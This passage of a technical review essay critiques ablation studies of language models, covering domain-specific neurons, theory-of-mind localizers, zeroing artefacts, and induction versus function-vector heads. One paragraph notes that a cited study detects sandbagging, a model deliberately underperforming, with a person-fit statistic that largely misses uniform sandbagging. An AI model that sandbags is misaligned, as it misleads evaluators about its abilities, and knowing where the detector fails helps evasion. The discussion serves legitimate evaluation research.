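L is the model's error on the questions, and ∂L/∂w is how fast that error changes as w changes. The product estimates how much the error would change if w were set to zero. Kim and colleagues set the top 1.024% of the weights in the MLP layers, the layers that contain the neurons, to zero. When they chose from all the weights, including those of the attention heads, accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, fell from 77% to about 10%. With only MLP weights removed, the model still wrote fluently but made more mistakes. One problem asks how long a woman walks in five working days if she walks for 5 minutes in each of her 8 hours at work. The altered model answered 12,000 minutes instead of 200.

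The Ability Impact Score measures the damage:

AIS = (P − P_a) / (P − P_chance)

P is the intact model's score on a benchmark, P_a is its score without the weights for ability a, and P_chance is the score from guessing. An AIS of 1 means the score fell to P_chance without those weights, and a negative AIS means it rose.

Removing the quantitative weights lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%. Guessing scores 0 on this benchmark, so the AIS should be (0.773 − 0.742) / 0.773 = 0.04, but the paper's full table of scores gives 0.06. The mismatch is larger for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, where removing the weights for recalling details from a passage lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%. The AIS should be 0.33, but the table gives 0.09. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, though the broad pattern may still hold.

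In that table, every benchmark depends on several abilities. For GSM8K, the quantitative weights tie for sixth out of ten, behind five others, including those for long-term knowledge (0.091), relationships between people or things (0.087) and analogies (0.083). LogiQA, a logical reasoning benchmark, depends more on the weights for the order of events (0.033) than on those for deduction (0.019). The largest effects are on programming problems.

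Kim and colleagues report that a few ablations raised scores by 1 to 2 percentage points on LogiQA and on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and suggest that irrelevant abilities can distract the model. But the lowest AIS on WinoGrande is −0.0016. Since each question has two options, a model can score at most 50 points above chance, so this is a gain of at most 0.08 points, or one question in 1,250. On LogiQA the gain is at most 0.74 points, and differences this small don't need an explanation.

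Kim and colleagues also profiled a Qwen and a Mistral model. They compared the models' ten scores on each benchmark using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The results ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64, and the researchers treat profiles that score above 0.5 as broadly consistent. However, very different profiles can also score above 0.5. In the Llama model, the abilities that matter most for GSM8K tend to matter least for LogiQA. The two profiles correlate at −0.65, but their similarity by the same formula is 0.68. A mean of 0.64 is therefore little evidence that the three models rely on the same abilities.

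### Whether a set of questions picks out an ability

Even if all these scores were exact, it would be unclear what the rows of the table stand for. The name "quantitative reasoning" describes the questions, but the weights are whichever ones matter for answering them. These include weights used for reading English and choosing among four options, which all ten sets of questions require.

The GSM8K result could mean that school mathematics problems depend only moderately on quantitative reasoning, or that the selected weights are not the ones the model uses for quantitative reasoning. Kim and colleagues assume that the row labels are correct and draw conclusions about the benchmarks. It seems more sensible to me to assume that GSM8K requires arithmetic and draw conclusions about the labels.

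Missing controls make the labels harder to defend. Kim and colleagues validated their method by asking people to classify the questions and by checking that the altered models still wrote fluently. Neither check shows that removing the quantitative weights hurts quantitative questions more than the other nine kinds. They also didn't remove random weights for comparison. All ten scores for GSM8K are between 0.04 and 0.10, roughly what we would expect if removing any 1% of important weights did similar damage.

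In psychometric terms, these abilities look more formative than reflective, because if the researchers wrote different questions, a different set of weights would by definition count as the ability. A realist about these abilities needs evidence that several independently written sets of questions lead to the same weights, and that removing those weights has the same effects each time.

### Damage within and across domains

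In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of agreement between tasks. They tested six models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a separate network in the human brain.

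Every problem came in two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues scored each neuron using both versions:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in that neuron. A neuron gets a high score only if it both distinguishes the two versions and affects the answer. The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model.

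They then ran the model on a different task, giving those neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative version of the new problem. For example, they could interfere with the neurons that mattered most for addition while the model solved a logic problem. They never tested a task's neurons on the same task, because worse performance there would not show whether other tasks also use those neurons.

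| Domain of the altered neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points for pairs of tasks within a domain and 2.5 points for pairs across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for two thirds of those pairs. It would be 19.1 points if the four domains counted equally. For social reasoning, the difference between the within-domain and cross-domain drops was not statistically significant.

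The pattern of damage was similar across models. For each pair of models, Han and colleagues compared the rank order of the effects using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.59, so two models will agree about which of any two ablation effects is larger roughly 80% of the time.

The size of the drops depends a lot on the method. In one Qwen model, accuracy on other formal tasks fell by 32.9 points when the researchers replaced the formal reasoning neurons' activations with those from the alternative problem, by 8.0 points when they used the neurons' average activations, and by 6.2 points when they set them to zero. For physical reasoning, the corresponding drops were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. Activations from the alternative problem remove information and also push the model towards a particular wrong answer, so the drops of 32.9 and 14.9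 points overstate how much the model loses without these neurons. Under all three methods, though, the damage was greater within domains than across them.

Tasks in the same domain also look alike. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, including sums with two or three numbers, written in digits or in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. The neurons might therefore reflect a shared format more than a shared kind of reasoning.

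To address this, Han and colleagues compared two ways of grouping the tasks. Groups based on how many neurons the tasks shared matched the four domains much better than groups based on the similarity of the texts. They also tested GPT-2, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks, and found little grouping apart from language. The GPT-2 result offers limited reassurance because the model usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which left little for the method to find, however the network was organised.

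### Separate parts inside each model and one factor between models

Factor analyses of leaderboards find a strong general factor, while Han and colleagues find largely separate sets of neurons for different domains. Both findings can be true because the factor analyses measure how scores vary between models, whereas disabling neurons changes the scores of a single model.

Suppose every model has four sets of neurons, one for each domain, with nothing in common. The quality of set k in model j is

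q_jk = 0.8 b_j + 0.6 u_jk

where b_j is the developer's training budget and u_jk is everything else that affects that set. All these quantities are unrelated and have a variance of 1. If each domain's test score equals the quality of its set, any two scores correlate at 0.64 across models, because both depend on the budget. The first principal component accounts for 0.64 + 0.36/4 = 73% of the variance, much like the general factors in real data. Yet disabling the formal reasoning neurons in any of these models would leave the other three scores exactly as they were.

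The models differ because of their training budgets, but each budget is fixed before a researcher alters the model, so no ablation can reveal it as a component. Conversely, ablation can reveal a component that every task needs, such as the attention pattern in BERT, but that component contributes nothing to a general factor if it works equally well in every model.

The neuron overlaps do count against one explanation of the general factor. In Thomson's theory, tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. If two tasks from different domains each have a set of important neurons, about 3% of all the neurons in the two sets belong to both. For sets of equal size, this means that they share about 6% of their neurons. If Thomson's processes were these neurons, the tasks should correlate across models at only about 0.06. Even with the top 5% of neurons, the predicted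 correlation is below 0.2, whereas Kearns found an average of 0.64 between benchmark tasks. A common influence on all the domains, such as scale or training data, seems more likely than shared neurons. (This assumes that the neurons contribute equally and vary independently, which is only a rough approximation.)

The models could still have a general mechanism. A neuron that does the same thing for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" gets an attribution of zero, even if the model can't add without it. The method is therefore bad at finding components that support every task in the same way. Han and colleagues also altered only neurons, so they could have missed a general mechanism that depends on attention heads.

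### Looking for theory of mind

Social reasoning was the weakest case in Han and colleagues' experiment. Two other studies looked specifically for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. They used a localizer, a method from brain imaging that compares activity during two closely matched tasks.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models two kinds of story. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model has to complete a sentence about where Tom will look first. In a matching story, a bus company changes its timetable but old printed copies remain, and the model has to identify what the old copies show. Both stories involve outdated information, but only Tom's involves a false belief. The researchers measured how much the activation of each unit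 (one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next) differed between the two kinds of story.

The researchers made eight localizers from different sets of stories. With each one, they zeroed the units with the largest differences, up to 1% of a model's units. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units with the smallest differences. They then tested the models on theory of mind and on pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If the two abilities share mechanisms, zeroing the same units should damage both and leave basic language skills intact.

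Tsvilodub and colleagues pooled the results in a Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The table shows the estimates with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Drop in theory of mind beyond the control ablation | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Drop in pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
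| Drop in pragmatics beyond the control ablation | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Drop in basic language skills | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Drop in pragmatics beyond the drop in language skills | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

If these effects are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, a drop of 0.25 would lower a model's score from 70% correct to 64.5%, while a drop of 0.06 would lower it only to 68.7%. About three quarters of the drop in theory-of-mind performance therefore also occurred when the researchers removed the least responsive units.

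The last two rows weaken the claim that the units are specialized. The researchers predicted that basic language skills would not decline, and they count the fifth row as support. But the interval in that row extends to 0.35, so the data are compatible with a decline as large as the one in theory of mind. The researchers also predicted a larger drop in pragmatics than in language skills, but the data did not clearly support this.

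The pooled estimate also doesn't show how the localizers differed. Ablating the selected units did more damage than the control ablation for only three of the eight localizers, and only marginally for one of those. The stories about communication, which seem closest to pragmatics, were not among the three. Removing the selected units also made the models worse at keeping track of objects in a text. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on this more basic skill. They call the evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive, which seems right.

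Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) got more discouraging results in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. One localizer compared 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs, and another compared hard sums with easy ones. They zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1% or a random 1%, repeating the random choice 15 times for each model.

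Removing the top units did not damage performance significantly more than the controls did. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random ones. Removing the units that the researchers had selected with sums also damaged performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the units they had selected with stories about beliefs.

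The bottom units had the lowest values on the scale, which means that they were more active for easy sums than for hard ones. They may well do something useful for arithmetic, which would make their result less surprising. Tsvilodub and colleagues' control units barely distinguished between the two conditions, so they make a more neutral comparison. But the bottom units' possible role in arithmetic doesn't explain why the top units did no better than random ones.

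The small number of stories might explain this. A researcher who selects the 1% of units with the largest differences will always get a full set, even if none of them has anything to do with beliefs. With only 10 stories of each kind, chance would give 1% of units a difference of more than 2.5 standard errors. Tsvilodub and colleagues used 100 stories for each condition and required a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of units tested.

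### What zeroing a unit can break

Kim et al., Tsvilodub et al. and Jamaa et al. all set parts of the network to zero. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) criticize this practice because activations and weights are seldom zero in normal use. A drop in performance may therefore only show that the rest of the network works badly on unusual input.

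Localizers make this worse because they compare activations, which tends to pick out units with activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Even storing these outliers' values less precisely can ruin the network's performance. Earlier researchers had zeroed units that responded differently to sentences and to lists of non-words, and had concluded that these units formed a language network. Hanna and colleagues reply that the earlier researchers might just have found and removed the outliers.

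Replacing activations with those from another natural input avoids the problem, but Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent for weights. The criticism therefore applies especially to Benchmark Profiling, where zeroing was the obvious way to remove a set of weights.

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits that could still do a task when activations in the rest of the model were replaced with those from a corrupted prompt. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Some tasks tested the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement and the plurals of made-up words. Others also required reasoning or knowledge, such as remembering which box contains an apple or naming the capital of France. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they could find that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

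The circuits did not divide neatly into two groups. Two circuits for formal language tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, while a circuit for a formal task and one for a task that required reasoning or knowledge shared 11%. The division was clearer when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. A circuit for one formal task typically recovered 11% of the performance on another formal task. When the circuit and the task came from different groups, the figures were 1% and 5%. The division is real but modest, since a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance is still far from being able to do the other task.

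This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues, who found that language tasks shared ten times as many neurons with each other as with tasks in other domains. The difference is probably due partly to the size of the sets. Hanna and colleagues tried to include everything a task needs, and every MLP layer was in every circuit, while Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of neurons. When Han and colleagues widened this to 5%, the average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the figures for circuits. In one model, damage across domains also rose from about 2 points to 16.6. The most important neurons for a task seem to be fairly specialized, but the model also relies on many others that serve several domains.

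### Held-out items and fair comparisons

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used zeroing but guarded against several of these problems. They tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used half of the pairs to find the top 1% of units and the other half to measure the damage from zeroing them. Without this split, they might have selected units that respond to particular words in the test sentences and mistaken them for units that handle the grammar.

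Removing the selected units lowered accuracy on the new sentences by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. To check whether outliers with large activations were driving the selection, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also made a fake contrast by labelling some grammatical sentences as ungrammatical. If so, the fake contrast should have picked out the same units repeatedly, but its selections from two halves of the data overlapped by only 1%, compared with 63% to 95% for the real contrasts. They also replaced the units' activations with averages and still found more damage than from random units.

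The average drop of 7.6 points does not describe each model. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma, 12.7 in Mistral and only 0.8 in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9.

Random units are a weak control if they differ from the selected ones in other ways. Suppose a researcher disables ten attention heads in the first layer and compares the damage with that from disabling ten random heads across the network. Greater damage from the first set might only show that early layers matter more. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compared removing particular component types with removing random sets of the same size. Average benchmark accuracy was similar, so most of the damage seems to come from how much was removed. Results for the random sets varied a lot because some included critical early layers.

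A control that disables the same number of random weights may not be enough either. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), disabling one type of attention weight in the lower layers of a small Gemma model cut the average length of its responses from 27.4 to 2.9. Disabling equally many random weights left it at 27.3, so the position of the damage matters. But disabling a whole part of the network may do more harm than disabling the same number of scattered weights, whichever part it is. A stricter control would disable another whole part of similar size.

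Comparing against one random set of heads isn't enough, since disabling that set might be unusually harmless or harmful. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) used ten random sets, each with the same number of attention heads from the same layers as the selected set. Disabling some of the selected sets did much more damage than disabling the random ones, while disabling others did no more. The damage from disabling random heads varied especially widely when the heads were mostly in the first layer.

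An ablation that does more damage than a random control still doesn't show that a component is specific to one ability, because the component might support everything the model does. The ablation must also be selective, meaning that it damages the target task more than other tasks. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets three conditions for parts of a model that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences. Removing them must change the model's scores for ungrammatical sentences more than removing random parts does, and it must leave scores for grammatical sentences almost unchanged. The difference between these two effects must also be larger than it is for random parts. This last condition matters because a significant effect on one task and a non-significant effect on another don't establish that the effects differ, as Tsvilodub and colleagues'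 language results show.

The intact model must also score high enough on the comparison task for an ablation to lower its score. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared a copying task with arithmetic in GPT-2. The intact model got 99.5% on the copying task and 0% on arithmetic. No ablation could have lowered the arithmetic score, so any damage to copying would have looked selective. Scores near 100% can also miss damage, because a model can become much less confident without changing its answers.

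Huang chose the five most important heads using one set of items and tested them on another. Disabling them did more damage than disabling nearly any of 1,000 random draws of heads, including draws matched by layer. But the evidence that the damage was specific to copying was only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.078, and the p-value rose to 0.274 in a larger repeat that Huang had committed to in advance. These heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other things.

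## How effects inside models relate to score differences between them

An ablation measures how much worse a model does without a component, while a leaderboard compares the scores of different models. A component with a large effect in an ablation may not help explain the differences on a leaderboard. For example, suppressing the attention pattern in BERT during training made the model worse at grammar, but among finished models, the pattern's strength was unrelated to how well they did on grammar.

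### Two components

Suppose each model's score on a test depends on components K and M and on the rest of the network:

score_j = 40 K_j + 4 M_j + e_j

K_j and M_j are the strengths of the two components in model j, and e_j is everything else. K has a strength of 1 in every model. M's strength averages 4 across models, with a standard deviation of 2.5. e_j has a variance of 25 and is unrelated to M.

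Removing K lowers every model's score by 40 points. Removing M lowers the score by 4 points per unit of strength, which is 16 points on average. In an ablation study, K therefore looks two and a half times as important as M.

K adds the same 40 points to every score, so it does not affect the differences between models. M contributes a variance of (4 × 2.5)² = 100. The total variance is 100 + 25 = 125, of which M explains 80%.

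| | Component K | Component M |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1 in every model | Average 4, standard deviation 2.5 |
| Average cost of removal | 40 points | 16 points |
| Variance it contributes | 0 | 100 |
| Share of the variance between models | 0% | 80% |

For example, two models might differ only in the strength of M, which is 6.5 in one and 1.5 in the other, and score 20 points apart. Removing K from both would lower each score by 40 points and leave the gap at 20, while removing M from both would close the gap.

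K's share also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose the researcher adds an equal number of older models that lack K but are otherwise similar. K's standard deviation is now 0.5, so it contributes a variance of (40 × 0.5)² = 400. The total variance rises to 525, of which K explains 76% and M only 19%. The original models are unchanged, and removing K from one of them still lowers its score by 40 points.

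### When a component explains score differences

Removal sets a component's strength to zero. To find out how much the component contributes to the differences between models, we have to imagine another intervention, which sets its strength S to the same value s in every model. The component's share is the proportion by which the variance of the scores then falls:

share = 1 − Var(score | do(S = s)) / Var(score)

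Setting K to 1 everywhere changes nothing, so its share is zero. Setting M to 4 everywhere reduces the variance from 125 to 25, so its share is 80%.

If the component adds a points per unit and its strength is unrelated to everything else that affects the score, the two quantities are

average removal cost = a × (average of S)

share = a² Var(S) / (a² Var(S) + Var(e))

The average drop in score from removing a component depends on the component's average strength, while its share of the score differences between models depends on how much that strength varies. For the share to be above zero, the component must affect scores within models (a ≠ 0) and vary in strength between them (Var(S) > 0). A component that helps about half of the models and harms the rest could have a large share and an average drop of zero.

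In real data, a component's strength is usually related to other things. Suppose a component has no effect on the scores, but its strength correlates at 0.8 with developers' training budgets, which correlate at 0.8 with the scores. The component's strength will then correlate with the scores at about 0.64 and seem to explain 41% of their variance. Conversely, if models with a strong M tend to be weak elsewhere, equalising M might leave the spread of scores as wide as before, even though M affects the scores.

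The drop in a model's score when a component is removed does not show how strong that component is, so researchers need a separate measure of strength. For example, every model may need a certain component to read the question, and that component may work equally well in all of them. Removing it reduces every score to zero, so a model that scored 80 loses 80 points and a model that scored 50 loses 50. The drops correlate perfectly with the original scores, but the component does not explain why one model scores higher than another.

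### One factor and several mechanisms

K is a mechanism that no factor analysis of scores would find. A factor can also exist without a shared mechanism.

Suppose half of the models do arithmetic and logic with M, and the other half do both with a different component, N. In each half, the component used has the same average and spread as before and adds 4 points per unit to both tests. Each test then has a variance of 125, and their covariance is 100, so they correlate at 0.8, just as they would if every model used M.

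Ablation would distinguish the two cases. Removing M lowers scores by 16 points on average in the first half of the models and by nothing in the second. Pooling all the models would give an average drop of 8 points, which matches neither half's average. Equalising either M or N would reduce the overall variance by 40%, although a single factor accounts for the full 80%.

This is local heterogeneity, and something similar could underlie the general factors in leaderboard scores, including the part that Kearns traced to model size. Extra parameters could strengthen one mechanism in one family of models and a different mechanism in another, and size would still look like a single factor.

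### Studies that could join the two levels

The simplest design is to measure a component's strength in many models and relate it to their scores. Researchers must first identify the same component in each model. They can't rely on position, because the third head in layer 5 of one network has no special connection to the third head in layer 5 of another. Trott identified heads by what they do, measuring how much of each head's attention went to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, each trained with nine seeds. In larger models, the strongest head's attention to the previous token reached a higher peak. These data could hardly show whether this component helps larger models score higher, because nearly everything else about the models also changes with size.

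Another design is to remove the component from every model and keep the individual results, because an average can hide differences as large as those between Gemma and DeepSeek in the grammar experiments. The researcher can then check whether removal costs rise with strength:

cost_j = α + β S_j + error

For M, α would be 0 and β would be 4, so a model with twice the strength would lose twice as much. If some models used N instead, they would form a separate cluster that loses nothing. The ablation establishes the effect in each model, but β still comes from comparing models whose strengths the researcher did not choose.

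The most direct experiment is to move a component's strength in one model towards its strength in another. If M explains the 20-point gap between the models with strengths of 6.5 and 1.5, then reducing the stronger model's M to 1.5 should lower its score by 20 points, and amplifying the weaker model's M to 6.5 should raise its score by 20. Reducing is probably safer, since amplifying a component can produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training. Copying activations from one model into the other would usually fail, because separately trained networks can represent the same information differently.

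### A test of exchangeability on items

Even if the stronger model's total score fell by exactly 20 points, it might not give the same answers as the weaker model. Researchers could test this kind of exchangeability directly in language models, but no published study appears to have done so. What follows is a proposal for such a test.

Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 items right and model B gets 65%. A researcher gradually scales down the output of one of A's components until A also scores 65%, then compares which items each model fails.

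Here are two possible outcomes for a test that is half arithmetic and half grammar.

| | Arithmetic | Grammar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, unaltered | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B, unaltered | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Model A with a narrow component weakened | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Model A with a broad component weakened | 66% | 64% | 65% |

The narrow component fails the test at once. The broad one passes at this level of detail, but model A might still be missing easy items while getting hard ones right. Single answers are too noisy to settle this, so the researcher should ask each item many times and compare the probabilities:

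distance = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i(weakened A) − p_i(B))²

Unaltered models with equal scores also differ, so the distance has to be compared with the usual distance between such models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a 40-item test could not separate 41 pairs of models by ability, yet the median pair disagreed on 1,052 items across all the tests. Some of that disagreement must be chance, but we shouldn't expect a weakened model to match B more closely than other models that score 65% do. If the weakened A's distance from B is within the normal range for those models, A is exchangeable with models at B's level, at least on this test.

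Psychometricians already have a way to check whether one examinee's answers are typical for its level. They add up how probable each answer was:

l = Σ_i [x_i log P_i + (1 − x_i) log(1 − P_i)]

Here x_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and P_i is the probability of a correct answer given by the item response curve. The person-fit statistic l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. A very negative value means that the examinee failed items it should have passed, or passed items it should have failed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses l_z to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The statistic detected sandbagging on selected items but largely missed uniform sandbagging. This limitation is useful for the exchangeability test, which is meant to identify weakened models that l_z cannot distinguish from ordinary weaker ones.

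As in the grammar experiments, the researcher should tune the alteration on half of the items and compare the models on the other half.

Developers often compress networks by pruning, which means deleting some of the weights. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that image-recognition networks kept nearly the same total accuracy after compression but behaved very differently on a small subset of images. *As easy as PIE* (2025) found that pruned and unpruned language models tended to disagree about news stories from less common categories. The unpruned models were also less accurate than usual on the examples where the two disagreed, so pruning seems to do the most damage where a model was already weak.

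The closest study to the proposed test is by Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including adding random noise to the weights, removing layers and three methods of compression, and scored them on 16 tasks with short answers. For each model and type of damage, they fitted

c_m = exp(−n_m h)

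where c_m is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model keeps on task m, h is the strength of the damage and n_m is the task's fragility. With h = 0.5, a task with a fragility of 1 keeps 61% and a task with a fragility of 2 keeps 37%. The equation fitted well, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance.

This resembles a one-factor model within a single network, with h as the factor and the fragilities as loadings. Because the researchers control h, the amount of damage, from outside, it is no more evidence of a general ability than a factor produced by changing the prompt.

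Tasks failed in much the same order under different kinds of random damage. Within a model, the orders under two kinds of damage typically correlated at 0.90. Across models, the typical correlations were 0.83 to 0.91. Tasks failed earlier if the undamaged model had only slightly preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. Models also lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones. Since undamaged models are less accurate on rare facts, a damaged strong model might look quite like a naturally weaker one.

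That would make the exchangeability test easier to pass but less informative. If random noise also brings model A to 65% and makes it fail the same items as B, then passing the test is not evidence for that component in particular. The researcher should weaken a second copy of A with noise as a control. The component would be a good candidate for what separates A from B only if weakening it brings A closer to B than the noise does. The control may matter less for long answers, where the order of failure was less stable. In Wang and Bagci's study, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their position on tasks such as programming and multi-step reasoning.

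### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in the prompt without changing its weights. For example, a model that has just read ten countries paired with their capitals may give the capital of an eleventh. Researchers have studied the causes of this ability by comparing models, following them through training and altering them, so it is a good example of how these kinds of evidence relate.

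For several years the leading explanation was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier and the model has just reached another "Mrs", the head finds what came after "Mrs" last time and makes "Dursley" more probable. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information to each token about the token before it.

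Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in the same period the measure rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability.)

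Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that some third development could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. The models might have begun to combine information across layers at that point, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. A one-layer model can't normally form induction heads, because it has no earlier layer to supply information about previous tokens. So the researchers changed the architecture to give each head direct access to that information. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual.

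They also ablated heads in small models. In the small models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, and described the evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

Their results include a real example of component K. After the jump, the measure stayed at roughly 0.4 nats in models of every size above one layer. Comparing only these finished models would have left almost no differences to explain, even though removing induction heads from the small ones destroyed most of the ability. Adding one-layer models would have made induction heads seem to explain nearly all the differences. Comparing sizes partway through training might not help either. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that when the heads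 form depends on the batch size and the length of the training texts, but not on model size.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) compared the strength of induction heads across eight small models. Each model's best induction head scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a scale where a random head scores about 0.01. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how much the models benefited from context, which was not statistically significant. With eight models, the correlation would have had to exceed about 0.74 to be significant, and the scores barely varied. The result is therefore compatible with induction heads being essential in all eight models or in none. Removing the best head clearly harmed copying in three of the models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family, even though the heads had similar scores.

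Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, challenged the leading explanation with ablations in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the capital". To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output from correct prompts and measured how much this restored the right answer.

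Yin and Steinhardt tested the models on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used and on few-shot accuracy, the share of new questions a model gets right after seeing ten solved examples. Function-vector heads behave somewhat like induction heads, typically scoring higher on induction than 90% to 95% of heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also removed the top heads of each kind while keeping any that were in the top 2% of the other kind.

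| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Advantage of later tokens over earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Large drop | Smaller drop |
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | About the same as removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger drop, in models above 345 million parameters |

Much of the disagreement with earlier work thus comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different outcomes. A component's effect depends on the outcome being measured, and here changing the measure reversed the ranking.

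The comparison slightly favored function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on the answers to few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. We would therefore expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy, even though the researchers chose and tested the heads on different tasks. But this difference in selection doesn't explain why removing induction heads from the larger models did no more damage than removing random heads, which is the stronger evidence against the older view.

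However, someone with only the training checkpoints might well credit induction heads for the rise in few-shot accuracy. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and continued to rise gradually.

Both kinds of evidence could be accurate, but for different stages of training. Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and none of the finished induction heads had started as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training, as Chen and colleagues did with the attention pattern in BERT.

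Differences between models in the strength of their heads don't match differences in the effects of removing those heads. Removing function-vector heads does more damage than removing induction heads, and the gap grows with model size. But the strength of function-vector heads showed no clear trend with size and was very low in Llama 2, the largest model. Induction scores were similar across models. Measuring only strength would not have revealed the trend in what the models rely on.

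Researchers can also use training to change a component's strength on purpose. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with up to 1 billion parameters and added to the training text short random sequences, each followed by an exact copy, mostly early in training. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads formed in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous than in models trained on natural text alone, but few-shot performance was about the same. Removing the strongest induction heads also did less harm to the models trained with copies. In the 500-million-parameter models, it lowered their scores on simple few-shot tasks by 10.3%, compared with 14.6% for models trained on natural text alone.

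This suggests that a model can have more of a component and depend on it less, perhaps because the extra heads are redundant. But the copies replaced natural text and made the models worse at predicting ordinary language, which could have cancelled out any benefit. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text did better on the simple tasks, but it also had more induction heads, so that result can't show that strengthening them is useless. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%, so the figures for individual models are noisy.

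In the newest of these studies, the models differ in how much they rely on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compares three models with the depth of an ordinary 3-billion-parameter network, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One is the ordinary network, one was "grown" from four layers by repeatedly duplicating layers during training, and one is "looped", meaning it runs some of its layers twice. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two early ones.

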